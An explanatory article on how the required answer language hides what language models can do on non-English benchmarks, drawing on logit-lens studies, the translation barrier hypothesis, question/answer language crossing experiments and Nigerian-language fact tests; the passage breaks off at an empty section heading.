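# How the required answer language can hide what language models can do in non-English tests

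## What a test score in another language is made of

Researchers compare how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, perform in different languages by giving them the same test in each language and counting the right answers. Scores are usually highest in English and lowest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to train on, even if many people speak them. A test that requires written answers in Yorùbá also tests how well the model writes Yorùbá, so a model can score low even when it has the knowledge and reasoning the test calls for.

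*PolyFact* (2026), a comparison of training methods for recalling facts consistently across languages, describes a model that had to give the answer "London" in Spanish. The researchers ranked the candidate words at each of the model's layers, the stages of computation between prompt and output. In the later layers, *London* ranked high but *Londres* ranked low, and the model failed to produce *Londres*. As this example shows, the failure can also occur in languages with plenty of training text, though it does the most harm where text is scarce. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate single words and found that they often reached the right concept in English or another well-supported language but could not then express it in a language such as Marathi.

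### Four steps between a question and a point

Call it the native condition when question and answer are both in the tested language. A model earns a point there only if four things go right. It has to extract the meaning of the question (comprehension), arrive at the right answer in whatever internal form or language (task solving), and write that answer in the required language (production). Then a grader, which may be a person, a text-matching program or another language model, has to recognise the answer as correct. The score is a product:

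native score = share understood × share of those solved × share of those written correctly × share of those credited

A weakness at any step pulls the whole number down, and the number alone gives no hint of where the weakness lies.

Comprehension fails when a model misreads a condition and then reasons soundly from the misreading. In a word problem from *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026), Patchy has three times the number of adopted kittens, which makes 3 × 7, but the model computed 3 × 12. Sometimes the fault is in the test. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) attributes part of models' apparent weakness on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated by humans into other languages, to the translations. In one English problem, every second glass costs 60% of the price, but in the German version each additional glass does, so a model that reads the German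 perfectly will get the problem wrong.

Task solving fails when the model lacks the fact or the reasoning ability in every language. Recognition fails during grading, outside the model. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) covers science and mathematics questions with images, in English and six Indian languages. Its grading procedure has to extract a letter or a number from each response. One model, Aya-Vision-8B, lost 13.2 points more in the Dravidian languages (Tamil, Telugu and Kannada) than in the Indo-Aryan ones (Hindi, Marathi and Bengali). About two-thirds of that difference depended on how the researchers scored responses when they couldn't extract an answer.

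The product is an idealisation. On a multiple-choice test, a model can earn a point by guessing, without understanding the question. Graders can also be too generous. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) checked an automated judge on a translated multiple-choice exam. The judge passed 66.0% of a sample of responses, while human reviewers passed 37.9%. The steps are also not fully separate inside the model. Bafna and colleagues found that the language a model had to write in affected how often the right concept appeared in its intermediate layers, so a hard output language can impair the solving step too.

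### Output-language bias and two things it resembles

Output-language bias is the error that the required answer language introduces into a measurement of task ability. A tester who uses the native score to estimate what a model can work out will get too low an estimate, because the score also reflects points lost in writing and grading answers in that language.

Language confusion occurs when a model answers wholly or partly in a language other than the required one. Its effect on the score depends on the grader. A model that replies in English to a request for Hindi skips the step of producing Hindi. A lenient grader will reward this, while a strict one will mark the answer wrong.

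A general preference for English is a separate issue. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had models judge between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, and swapped which language the correct answer was in. The judges mostly preferred the English answer, whether or not it was correct. This preference can distort grading, and so add to output-language bias if the judge is comparing answers across languages. Removing it would not help the model that cannot write *Londres*.

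### Separating the languages of question and answer

To find out at which step a model loses points, a tester can vary the language of the question and the language of the answer independently. With English and a tested language L, this gives four combinations.

| | Answer in English | Answer in L |
|---|---|---|
| **Question in English** | English baseline | English question, answer in L |
| **Question in L** | English-answer condition | Native condition |

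Most published comparisons set the English baseline against the native condition, which changes the language of both the question and the answer, so the causes of a drop can't be separated. Moving down the left-hand column changes only the question's language and keeps the answer in English, so a drop points to comprehension or to a bad translation of the question. da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, keep all answers in English for this reason. Moving along the bottom row keeps the question in L and changes only the answer's language, so a drop there comes from production and grading. The top row repeats that comparison without the difficulty of reading L, and the right-hand column repeats the reading comparison for a model that has to write in L.

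The change to the prompt can be as small as one word. In *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), a test on official statistics in English and four languages of Nigeria, the instruction names English instead of, say, Hausa as the answer language, while the question stays in Hausa.

Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 questions in English and loses no points to reading, writing or grading in English. Model B does equally well in English, and both models score 41 in language L.

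| Invented figures | Either model in English | Model A in L | Model B in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions understood | 100 | 90 | 55 |
| Solved | 80 | 72 | 44 |
| Written correctly | 80 | 43 | 42 |
| Credited by the grader | 80 | 41 | 41 |

Both models solve 80% of what they understand, in either language. When the questions are in L but the answers are requested in English, model A scores 72. Of its 39-point gap, 8 points therefore come from comprehension, 29 from production and 2 from grading. Taking its score of 41 with both questions and answers in L as its task ability would underestimate that ability by 31 points. Model B scores only 44 when it can answer in English, so 36 of its 39 points come from misreading. Model A needs practice at writing L, which would do almost nothing for model B.

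The share of a gap that comprehension accounts for depends on which cells of the table the tester compares. If model A is asked in English and must answer in L, it scores about 46, because it solves 80 questions and then loses the same proportion of them in writing and grading. By this comparison, production and grading account for 34 points of the gap and comprehension for only 5. Comprehension accounts for less here because many of the questions that the model misread would have been lost in writing or grading anyway.

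Yeom and colleagues ran a similar experiment, crossing six question languages with six requested answer languages for ten fairly small open models. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short free answers, an English question raised accuracy by 21.3 points when the requested answer was also in English and by 11.7 points when it was not. But the models often did not answer in the requested language. Human reviewers found that only 61.4% of sampled responses across the study's three tests complied with the request, and compliance was lowest for English, at 34.0%. When the researchers kept only compliant responses, the advantage of English on TriviaQA shifted from the question to the answer. Some of the apparent benefit of reading the question in English seems to have come from models answering in English when asked for another language, which the judge had been instructed not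 to penalise. A test that requests answers in English therefore needs to check that the answers are in English.

On the multiple-choice exam in the same study the pattern was quite different. English questions beat Hindi ones by 19.8 points, while the choice of answer language moved accuracy by at most 2.6. That is what one would expect when the grader reads only an option letter: there is hardly any production step left to fail. (The 19.8 is probably too high as a measure of reading, since the reviewers found major defects, mostly mistranslated or corrupted options, in up to 10 of the 24 Hindi items they audited.)

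Model A's large production loss should not be treated as typical. Afolabi and colleagues ran their English-answer condition on eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Averaged over the models, it changed accuracy by +0.5 points for Nigerian Pidgin, −0.9 for Hausa, −0.2 for Igbo and +1.9 for Yorùbá, so having to answer in the test language made little difference. Most of the answers are numbers, which take little Yorùbá to write, and the models lacked most of the facts, with none getting more than 31% of the Nigerian statistics right in any language. The result may not apply to facts the models have learned. On matching questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, where the models had many of the facts, average accuracy fell by 22 to 24 points between English and Yorùbá. The English-answer run covered only the Nigerian questions, so it is unknown how much of that larger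 loss came from production.

### How large the gap is

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text exists in it. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists similar numbers of native speakers for Telugu (83 million) and German (76 million), but German makes up 5.21% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and Telugu makes up 0.03%. English makes up 42.62%. Researchers commonly use such figures to sort languages into high, middle and low resource levels, but the boundaries are loose. *MuBench* puts Finnish in the low group with Telugu, though Finnish has more than ten times Telugu's share of the archive, and puts Urdu, at 0.04%, in the middle group.

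MuBench is a set of widely used English tests in 61 languages, with the same items in each so that question difficulty does not vary with the language. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, averaged 78% in English, 67% in Telugu and 58% in Burmese. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 62% in English, 45% in Telugu and 42% in Swahili. Larger models tended to score higher, with some exceptions, but did not reliably close the gap with English. On HellaSwag, where models pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage, the average shortfall from English in the Qwen2.5 family was 20.5 points for the smallest model, 36.9 for a mid-sized one and 28.8 for the largest. The smallest model also scored poorly in English, which left the least room for a shortfall.

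These are no longer the strongest models, and the newest ones lose less accuracy. In the NaijaFacts tests, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all of their accuracy on British and American statistics when the question was in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third.

In most of MuBench's tests of open models, Han and colleagues had the models write nothing and counted the option a model gave the highest probability as its choice, so the MuBench gap should not be put down to writing. Weak Telugu can still lower a model's score, since the score depends on the probabilities it assigns to Telugu text, but the model never has to produce the Telugu word itself. Much of the field also tests models on choosing rather than writing. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, classified 2,024 papers from 2021 to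 2024 and found that 66.5% dealt only with discriminative tasks, such as choosing a label or an option, while 23.5% dealt only with generating text. Output-language bias has the most room to affect results in the generation-only papers and in the 10% that covered both kinds of task.

### Two meanings of capability

Whether the 31 missing points in the invented example are an error depends on what the test is for. If "capability" means what a model can work out, the native score of 41 badly understates it, because Model A can work out 72 of the questions when they are asked in L. The 72 is the score to use when deciding whether the model has a given piece of knowledge, or whether more training in reading L would help.

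The word can also mean what a speaker of the language can get from the model. A person who reads only L gets 43 correct answers, including the two that the grader missed. The 29 that the model solved but could not write are no use to that person, so it is right to count them as failures for this purpose. Afolabi and colleagues chose the native condition as their main one because it matches how a speaker would use the model. A speaker who also reads English, or has a good translation program, would get a number of correct answers somewhere between the two figures.

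Multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to how well a model serves speakers of a language. Wu and colleagues also studied chatbot requests in six languages and found that writing tasks were the largest category, at 30 to 45%. All six languages, which included English and Chinese, were well-resourced, so the figure may not carry over to Telugu or Hausa. If it does, a test that accepts an option letter leaves out what those users depend on most, the model's writing in their language.

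## Evidence inside the model that an answer is found and then lost

With a real model, unlike the invented model A, a tester sees only the written answers and has to estimate how many questions the model solved. The tester can request answers in English, or look inside the model to check whether the right answer was there, in some language, before the model wrote a wrong one. Outside researchers can look inside only open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

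### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. The model's layers revise these vectors one after another. After the last layer, the model rescales the final token's vector and multiplies it by a table of numbers called the unembedding matrix, which produces one score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to choose the next token.

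The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, carries out this last step early. ("Logit" is the technical name for the scores.) The researcher takes the vector h after layer i and computes

probabilities at layer i = softmax(W × norm(hᵢ))

where norm is the rescaling, W is the unembedding matrix and softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. The calculation works at any layer because all the vectors have the same length. The top-ranked token is roughly what the model would write if it stopped there.

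*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta. When the model was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the logit lens showed *Ottawa*, in English, in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese name for Toronto.

Readings from middle layers need some caution because training fits the unembedding matrix only to the last layer's vectors. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers because earlier readings can be badly calibrated. It also treats a reading as a sign that a word can be decoded at that layer, not as proof that the model later uses it.

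### The translation barrier hypothesis

Bafna and colleagues proposed that models write in languages other than English in two stages. The middle layers work out what to say, largely independently of the answer's language, and the last few layers put it into that language. Their translation barrier hypothesis is that failures in the second stage cause much of the poor text that models produce in low-resource languages. If that is right, developers could concentrate on the last few layers, but if the first stage fails too, there is a stronger case for having the model answer in English and translating the answer with a separate program.

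The single-word test used 400 common English words, split equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, with translations and synonyms in 35 other languages from Google Translate. The models received each word in Spanish, Hindi or Telugu, with instructions in English, and had to translate it into each of 36 target languages, making 108 language pairs. The two models were Cohere's Aya-23-8B, which officially supports 23 languages, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which supports eight. Neither supports Telugu, Marathi or Yorùbá. Here, "solving" means working out the meaning of the word, and "translating" means finding the word for that meaning in the target language.

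The readings fitted the two-stage picture. When the researchers gave a model the Spanish word *lento* (slow) and asked for the Uzbek translation, the reading from one late layer was *chậm*, which is Vietnamese for slow. Correct words in the middle layers were mostly in languages other than the target, which dominated only in about the last four layers. Of the correct final answers, 91.6% for Llama and 92.6% for Aya had also appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the target.

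To measure how much each stage contributes to failure, Bafna and colleagues defined the translation loss for a word x as

TL(x) = (highest value of M′ at any layer before the last) − M

M′ is 1 if a layer's output matches a listed word for the concept in any language except the source language, and 0 otherwise. M is 1 if the final output matches a listed word in the target language, and 0 otherwise. The share of failures that come from translation is the sum of TL over all the words divided by the number of wrong final answers.

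Suppose that, for one language pair, 280 of the 400 words are right at some intermediate layer and 100 are right at the end. The translation loss is the difference, 180, so translation accounts for 60% of the 300 failures. The other 120 words were never right at any layer, and the method attributes those failures to task solving.

Translation was the larger cause of failure in 65% of language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. The averages depended heavily on the language of the given word.

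| Language of the given word | Failures due to translation, Aya-23-8B | Failures due to translation, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Aya got the meaning of only about 25% of the Telugu words at any layer, against 85% of the Spanish ones, so for most Telugu words it had nothing to translate. Bafna and colleagues conclude that task solving is the bottleneck when the source language is low-resource. This fits Aya much better than Llama, where translation still caused slightly more than half of the failures from Telugu. The highest share of translation failures they mention is 91.1%, for Llama translating from Spanish into Marathi.

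The target language sometimes had a large effect on the solving step. With Spanish words, Aya had the right concept at some layer 32.9 percentage points less often when the target was Amharic than when it was English. This fits poorly with a stronger version of the two-stage idea in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), which holds that models translate through features shared by all languages and tasks. It predicts that a model's ability in each of two languages separately is enough to predict how well it translates between them.

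### How generous the count of solved words is

The method gives a model many more chances to be right in its intermediate layers than in its final answer. An intermediate success can come from any of several layers and in any of 35 languages. The word lists average 7.5 entries per concept for English and 12.9 for Russian. Together, the lists contain about 200 acceptable words for each Spanish word, or somewhat fewer where languages share a spelling. The final answer gets one attempt, with an average of 2.3 acceptable words in Marathi and only one in Telugu and Amharic.

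The grader therefore wrongly counts a model as having found the answer and lost it when the model writes a good Marathi synonym that isn't on the list. This raises the translation share most for the languages with the shortest lists, which are mostly low-resource. Portuguese has 8.6 words per concept and Nepali 1.1, so some of the apparent difference between them must come from the lists. Bafna and colleagues had people rate the lists for Polish and Turkish, and both were rated well, but those lists have about ten words per concept.

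A top-ranked word can also count as an intermediate success no matter how low its probability is. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025), which uses the logit lens on a related model, ignores anything below a probability of 0.1 to reduce false matches.

The method can also err in the opposite direction, because a middle layer may contain the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix can't turn into a word. The method then counts a later failure as a failure to solve the task. The 65% and 78% are therefore not strict upper limits, but the 91.1% for Marathi is probably too high.

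### Facts that the model finds in English

Translating a common word takes little problem-solving, so production failures would be expected to make up a large share of the errors. Factual questions also require recalling the fact, which can fail in any language. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on simple facts such as the main religion of Thailand, with prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the logit lens showed the right English answer as the top prediction at around layer 21, but the model did not produce it in the language of the prompt. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer was never the top prediction.

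Out of every 100 questions, the model got about 21 right, found but then lost the answer to 17, and never found the answer to 62. Production therefore plays a much smaller role here than in the word-translation test. This may be partly because all five languages are well-resourced, so the final step is easier than it would be in Marathi. Lu and colleagues also counted only answers that surfaced in English, so they would have missed any that surfaced in another language.

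They then asked the same model to translate the answers directly, for example to put *mammal* into Spanish. It got 56.1% right, which they compare with its 21.3% score on the factual questions. That score also reflects facts the model never found, so a fairer comparison is with the conversion rate, the share of answers found in English that the model went on to write correctly in the other language. This was 39.56%. The model can therefore translate many of these words but does so less reliably when answering a question.

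An intervention supports this. The researchers averaged the model's internal vectors over many translation prompts, subtracted the average over factual prompts, and added the difference to the model's state at layer 21 while the model was answering factual questions. The conversion rate rose to 67.74% and improved most in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The vector was the same for every question and every language, so it can't have supplied the answers. It seems to have made the model use a translation ability it already had.

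Some of the 62 questions in the never-found group may also be recoverable. When English prompts worked, the category asked for (such as "religion") became the top reading partway through the layers, before the answer did. This happened at layer 16 for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.65% of prompts in other languages. Putting five solved examples in the prompt brought the other languages closer to English. Adding a second vector, derived from prompts with such examples, had a similar effect, and the two vectors together raised accuracy by an average of 19 points. For these questions, the model held the fact but failed to look it up. This is a failure of comprehension or task solving, so letting the model answer in English would not fix it.

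The rest may have a less hopeful explanation. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that models learn facts in a language mainly when those facts appear often in training text. Transfer from one language to another is limited and mostly confined to relations that involve names. If so, many facts that a model gives correctly in English may not be available to it when the question is in Yorùbá.

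### Repairing the last step

If models lose answers in the last few layers, then replacing those layers should recover some of them. Wang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. For each language, they used questions the model had answered correctly to fit a linear formula that maps a late layer's output directly to the final layer's, then replaced the model's last layers with it. Average accuracy rose from 71.47% to 76.08% for LLaMA2 and from 43.24% to 51.67% for BLOOM. This net gain corrected about 16% of LLaMA2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's, not far from the 21.7% of errors that Lu and colleagues attributed to conversion in a different model.

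Wang and colleagues also tried a more obvious remedy. They used the logit lens to read out the top token at the same late layer, then ran it through a translation program. Accuracy was only 13.93% for LLaMA2 and 15.68% for BLOOM. A single token is often only part of an answer, and in LLaMA2 they took it from layer 30, where the model had already started to move out of English. Still, the result shows that having the right answer at some layer is far from producing an answer someone could use. A researcher who already knows what to look for can find the right answer with the logit lens, but a developer who wants to extract answers doesn't know which layer to trust for each question.

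*PolyFact* tried to repair the conversion with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For each fact, the model answered the same multiple-choice question in 12 languages. It earned a point for each correct answer, lost half a point for each answer that matched none of the options, and got a bonus if all 12 were right. The model that had failed to produce *Londres* was OLMo-2-7B, which was trained mostly on English. After the reinforcement learning, *Londres* ranked higher than before in the early layers and above *London* in the later ones. A Chinese example showed the same change.

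Accuracy on questions with free-form answers rose from 24.6% to 33.0% in the languages used in training and from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten others. Not all of this gain came from better conversion. *PolyFact*'s analysis of failures found that most of it came from fewer incoherent answers, such as random numbers or the word "what". In languages written in the Latin alphabet, the training caused nearly as many new cases of answering in English as it eliminated. Accuracy in English, where answers need no conversion, rose by about 11 points, more than in Japanese (8.7) or Chinese (5.4). The *Londres* example shows that training can repair the last step, but it doesn't show how often this happened.

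### Whether models "think in English"

The *Ottawa* and *London* examples have encouraged the idea that language models think in English and translate at the end. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, tested this on whole sentences in four larger models. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the words for water, lake and sun appeared in English in the middle layers before they came out in French, but grammatical words such as *du* and *le* did not. The count is clearer in Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English. There, the share of words that passed through English was lowest in Aya-23-35B (41%), which Cohere trained on 23 languages, and highest in Gemma-2-27B (71%), which Google trained mainly on English.

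Schut and colleagues also tried to push the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector to their internal state. Vectors derived from English sentences worked better than vectors derived from the language the model was writing in. This is stronger evidence than the readings alone, because adding a vector changes what the model writes.

Other models rely on English less. Wang and colleagues found that the middle layers of BLOOM gave a mixture of English, French, Spanish and German, while those of LLaMA2 gave mostly English. English made up 31.3% of BLOOM's training text and 89.7% of LLaMA2's. In Bafna and colleagues' experiment, 48.5% of the correct intermediate words were English for Llama, compared with 30.7% for Aya. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen-3 moved into English at an earlier layer than two models with extra training in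 Japanese.

The choice of method also affects which language a model appears to use internally. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same internal vectors. The first was the ordinary logit lens. The second, the tuned lens, applies a learned correction to each layer so that its vectors look more like those of the last layer. The third groups vectors by the language of the text that produced them and finds which group a new vector most resembles, without converting vectors into words. The ordinary logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two, which favoured the languages of the task. For Llama-3.1, it pointed strongly to English in layers where the grouping method already pointed to the language of the prompt.

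None of the three can be treated as ground truth. The tuned lens, for example, learns to predict the final layer, so it may show the final language too early. But their disagreement is a good reason not to conclude from the logit lens alone that models think in English.

The translation barrier hypothesis can still be true despite this objection, because it requires the right concept to be present before the last layers, but not necessarily in English. A general lean towards English might make English words appear in the middle layers, but it wouldn't make *Ottawa* appear when the question is about Canada. The objection is a bigger problem for counts like the one by Lu and colleagues, which rely on the right answer being readable in English.

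### Changing the model's state to test the order of the steps

Reading a layer shows what can be decoded there, but testing what affects the output requires an intervention. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, intervened in three models, including the recent Qwen3.5-9B. They took passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and ran the model in both directions. Then they copied only the vector for the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, at one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the vector from a good run on a different passage.

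In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying a vector at layer 16 switched the output to English when the good run was into English, whichever passage the vector came from. From layer 17, a vector from the right passage helped more than one from the wrong passage, so by then the vector carried content. The choice among languages other than English mostly took hold at layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B went through the same steps in the same order, at somewhat different depths.

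| Layer at which each step begins | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

This is good evidence that models settle on the content of an answer before its language. But the lean towards English comes before the content, so if the logit lens shows English words in a middle layer, that doesn't by itself mean the model has found anything.

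The experiment is much weaker evidence of how often models find an answer and then lose it. Qian and Scherrer also used a multiple-choice reading test, choosing questions that a model got right in one language and wrong in another. In Gemma, copying the vector from the successful run into the failing run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A vector from another question gave no more than 26%, about the same as guessing. If the failing run had already held the right answer at that point, copying the vector should have made little difference. The model also only had to pick a letter, so it didn't need to translate an answer. These failures look like misreading or failed reasoning, and they occurred in models with the same two-stage order that Bafna and colleagues describe.

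### Longer answers and larger models

Most of these experiments used single words or short facts. In an essay, the model would have to alternate between the two stages many times, and any badly chosen word would become part of the text it continues from. Bafna and colleagues applied the logit lens to a model translating a few French sentences into Chinese. One translation was mostly English with some Chinese at layer 25 of 32, Chinese except for the word "minute" at layer 29, and all Chinese at the last layer. This looks like the same process, but they did not count failures, and they point out that it's hard to say what a correct intermediate answer would be for longer text.

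The models are also small and mostly from 2023 to 2025. Bafna and colleagues repeated their test on Llama 3.1 70B with four language pairs. It had the right concept at some layer about as often as the small version did, but its final answer was right more often. Translation therefore accounted for a smaller, though still large, share of its failures. This limited evidence suggests that larger models improve mainly at writing the answer, and that the barrier should shrink as models grow.

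For the strongest models there is only indirect evidence. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), recent models translated texts through a sequence of languages and back. On sequences of African and South American languages, Google's Gemini-3-Flash reached a quality score of at least 80 out of 100 on 59.2% of the texts, and the next-best model did so on 32.0%. So most of the models tested still handled low-resource languages poorly in early 2026. In a round trip, a model has to both read and write each language, so the scores don't show which of the two went wrong. Google has not published Gemini's weights, so outside researchers would have to find out by changing the language it has to write in and comparing its answers.

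## Experiments that change what the model has to write

A tester can reduce how much a model has to write in the tested language by accepting an option letter or an answer in English. If weak writing was hiding right answers, either change should recover some of them. Two experiments reached opposite conclusions. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2025) compared option letters with written answers and concluded that writing in the required language is the main barrier. Afolabi and colleagues requested English answers to questions in four Nigerian languages and concluded that writing in the required language is not the main barrier.

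### Option letters and written answers

Qi and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's prompt. Speakers of low-resource languages often depend on passages in other languages. In one of the study's datasets, 91% of the Yorùbá questions had relevant passages only in other languages. The researchers kept the question, the instructions and the required answer in the user's language and changed only the language of the passage. They tested four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets that together cover 48 languages.

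The most informative comparison uses Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions translated from English into 41 languages. One question asks which god replaced Enlil as the supreme god of Mesopotamia. The multiple-choice version lists Horus, Inanna, Marduk and Isis, and the model has to answer with the letter C. The open version lists no options, so the model has to write *Marduk* in the language of the question.

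| Accuracy (%), average over 42 languages | Letter, passage in question's language | Letter, passage in another language | Words, passage in question's language | Words, passage in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 55.0 | 55.0 | 51.4 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.0 | 66.2 | 51.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.4 | 57.0 | 47.6 | 30.3 |

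When the models answered with a letter, the language of the passage hardly affected their scores. When they answered in words, they scored between 14.5 and 19.3 points lower if the passage was in another language. The models did use the passage in the letter version. Aya scored 46.6% without one and about 8 points higher with one, whatever its language. Qi and colleagues take this to mean that the models understand passages in other languages well enough but have trouble putting the answer into the right language.

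Part of the contrast comes from the answer options. A model given four names can spot *Marduk* in a foreign passage without understanding much of the rest. But another result from the study also suggests that models can read languages they have had little training in. Aya-Expanse does not officially support Thai, yet a Thai passage helped it answer questions in every other language of XQuAD, a reading test with the same passages in 12 languages.

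### Why written answers got worse

The grader in this study gave a point only if the response contained the full reference answer verbatim. The researchers also identified relevant passages by searching for that string. A relevant passage in the question's language therefore contained the exact words needed for a point, and the model only had to copy them. If the passage was in another language, the model had to translate the answer and arrive at the same wording.

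On XQuAD, Aya's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 31.7% when the passage was in a different language from the question. Qi and colleagues read 40 of the Spanish and Chinese questions that Aya had got right with one passage but not the other. In most of them, the answer marked wrong was also correct. The reference answer to one Spanish question was *evolución de la lengua y la literatura alemanas* (evolution of the German language and literature). Given the English passage, Aya wrote *idioma*, another word for language, instead of *lengua*, and its answer was marked wrong.

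Many other answers were correct but in the language of the passage. On Global-MMLU, these made up 9.6% of Aya's answers and accounted for about half of its 19.3-point drop. On MKQA, a set of everyday factual questions, they accounted for nearly the whole drop. When the researchers gave credit for correct answers in any language, Gemma scored 65.5% when the passage was in the question's language and 65.1% when it was in another language.

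An answer in the wrong language is useless to many users, but it doesn't prove that the model couldn't write in the right language. The clearest evidence comes from Global-MMLU questions in English. When the passage wasn't also in English, Aya's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 32.7%, and a further 30.8% of its answers were correct but in the passage's language. Because Aya can write English, those answers show language confusion rather than weak writing.

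Gemma and Qwen rarely made this mistake in English, but their English scores still fell by 8.1 and 9.8 points when the passage was in another language. Their average losses over all 42 languages were 14.5 and 17.3 points. This rough comparison suggests that more than half of the drop would have occurred even if both models wrote every language as well as they write English. The remaining 6 or 7 points are a more believable estimate of how much weak writing lowers scores on short answers.

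### What the letter version leaves in place

Qi and colleagues changed the language of the passage, but the question itself always stayed in the user's language, along with the options. Their finding that models understand foreign passages therefore says little about whether models understand questions in Yorùbá. The letter scores suggest that they often don't. With a relevant passage in the question's own language and only a letter to write, Gemma got 83.3% of the English questions right, 61.2% of the Telugu ones and 38.7% of the Yorùbá ones. Guessing would give 25%. (The Yorùbá figure rests on at most 389 questions, because the researchers found Yorùbá passages for no more than that.)

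In a few languages, Aya seems to have often failed even to give a letter in the required format. In Amharic, for example, it scored 5.9%, far worse than guessing. In others, such as Yorùbá, it scored about the same as guessing, so the language of the passage can't make much difference. Results in those languages don't help show that models read foreign passages well, but the results in German and Arabic do. Aya got about three-quarters of the questions right in both, and its scores with the two kinds of passage were within a point of each other.

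Yeom and colleagues, who did vary the language of the question, estimated how much of the variation in accuracy came from that language and how much from the requested answer language. On their multiple-choice exam, the question's language accounted for 56.6% of the variation they could explain. On the general-knowledge questions with free answers, it accounted for 51.0%, the answer language for 37.4%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. The answer language therefore matters a good deal when a model has to write words, but it mattered less than the question's language on both tests.

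### English answers to questions about Nigeria

Afolabi and colleagues designed their test to separate two reasons for a wrong answer: the model can't cope with the language, or it doesn't have the fact. Native speakers and statisticians at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions in Nigerian languages, mostly about population and health statistics, and translated them into English. The researchers then asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. The table sets the small changes from the English-answer run, which covered only the Nigerian questions, beside how far each language fell short of English:

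| Question language | Native accuracy (%) | Points below English (20.1%) | Change when answering in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 17.5 | 2.6 | +0.5 |
| Hausa | 15.1 | 5.0 | −0.9 |
| Igbo | 13.2 | 6.9 | −0.2 |
| Yorùbá | 11.2 | 8.9 | +1.9 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that when a model gets a Nigerian fact wrong in Yorùbá, the cause is missing knowledge, not trouble writing the answer. They have fairly good evidence that writing isn't the cause, but not enough to conclude that the model lacks the knowledge.

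The main difficulty is a floor effect, meaning that scores were so low in every condition that there was little room for a difference to show. The models averaged only 20.1% when both question and answer were in English. If that is the most they could have reached, answering in English could have added at most 8.9 points in Yorùbá and 2.6 in Pidgin. The 1.9-point gain in Yorùbá is about a fifth of that maximum and amounts to only about 15 answers out of 800 (100 questions put to eight models), so it could easily be chance. The effective sample is smaller than 800, because 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions draw on a single survey report, and a model that has learned one of its tables can answer several of them.

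The results for individual models make a floor effect a less convincing explanation. Mistral Large 3 got 17% right in English and averaged 6% in the four Nigerian languages, a gap of about 11 points that answering in English could have narrowed. Answering in English changed its average by no more than 2 points, as was true for all eight models. If Mistral had been finding the answers but failing to write them in the Nigerian languages, its average should have risen more.

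But the models had very little to write, since only 11 of the 100 Nigerian questions have answers that aren't numbers. For at least one of those, the expected answer is an English name, *National Population Commission*, in all five languages. The models also did best on those 11 questions, getting 59.8% right, compared with 8.6% of the questions from the large survey. Even if answering in English had raised accuracy on the 11 questions by 10 points, the average over all 100 would have risen by only 1.1 points. The experiment shows that having to write numbers in Yorùbá makes models miss few of them, but it can't show much about writing sentences.

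### Facts a model has but doesn't reach

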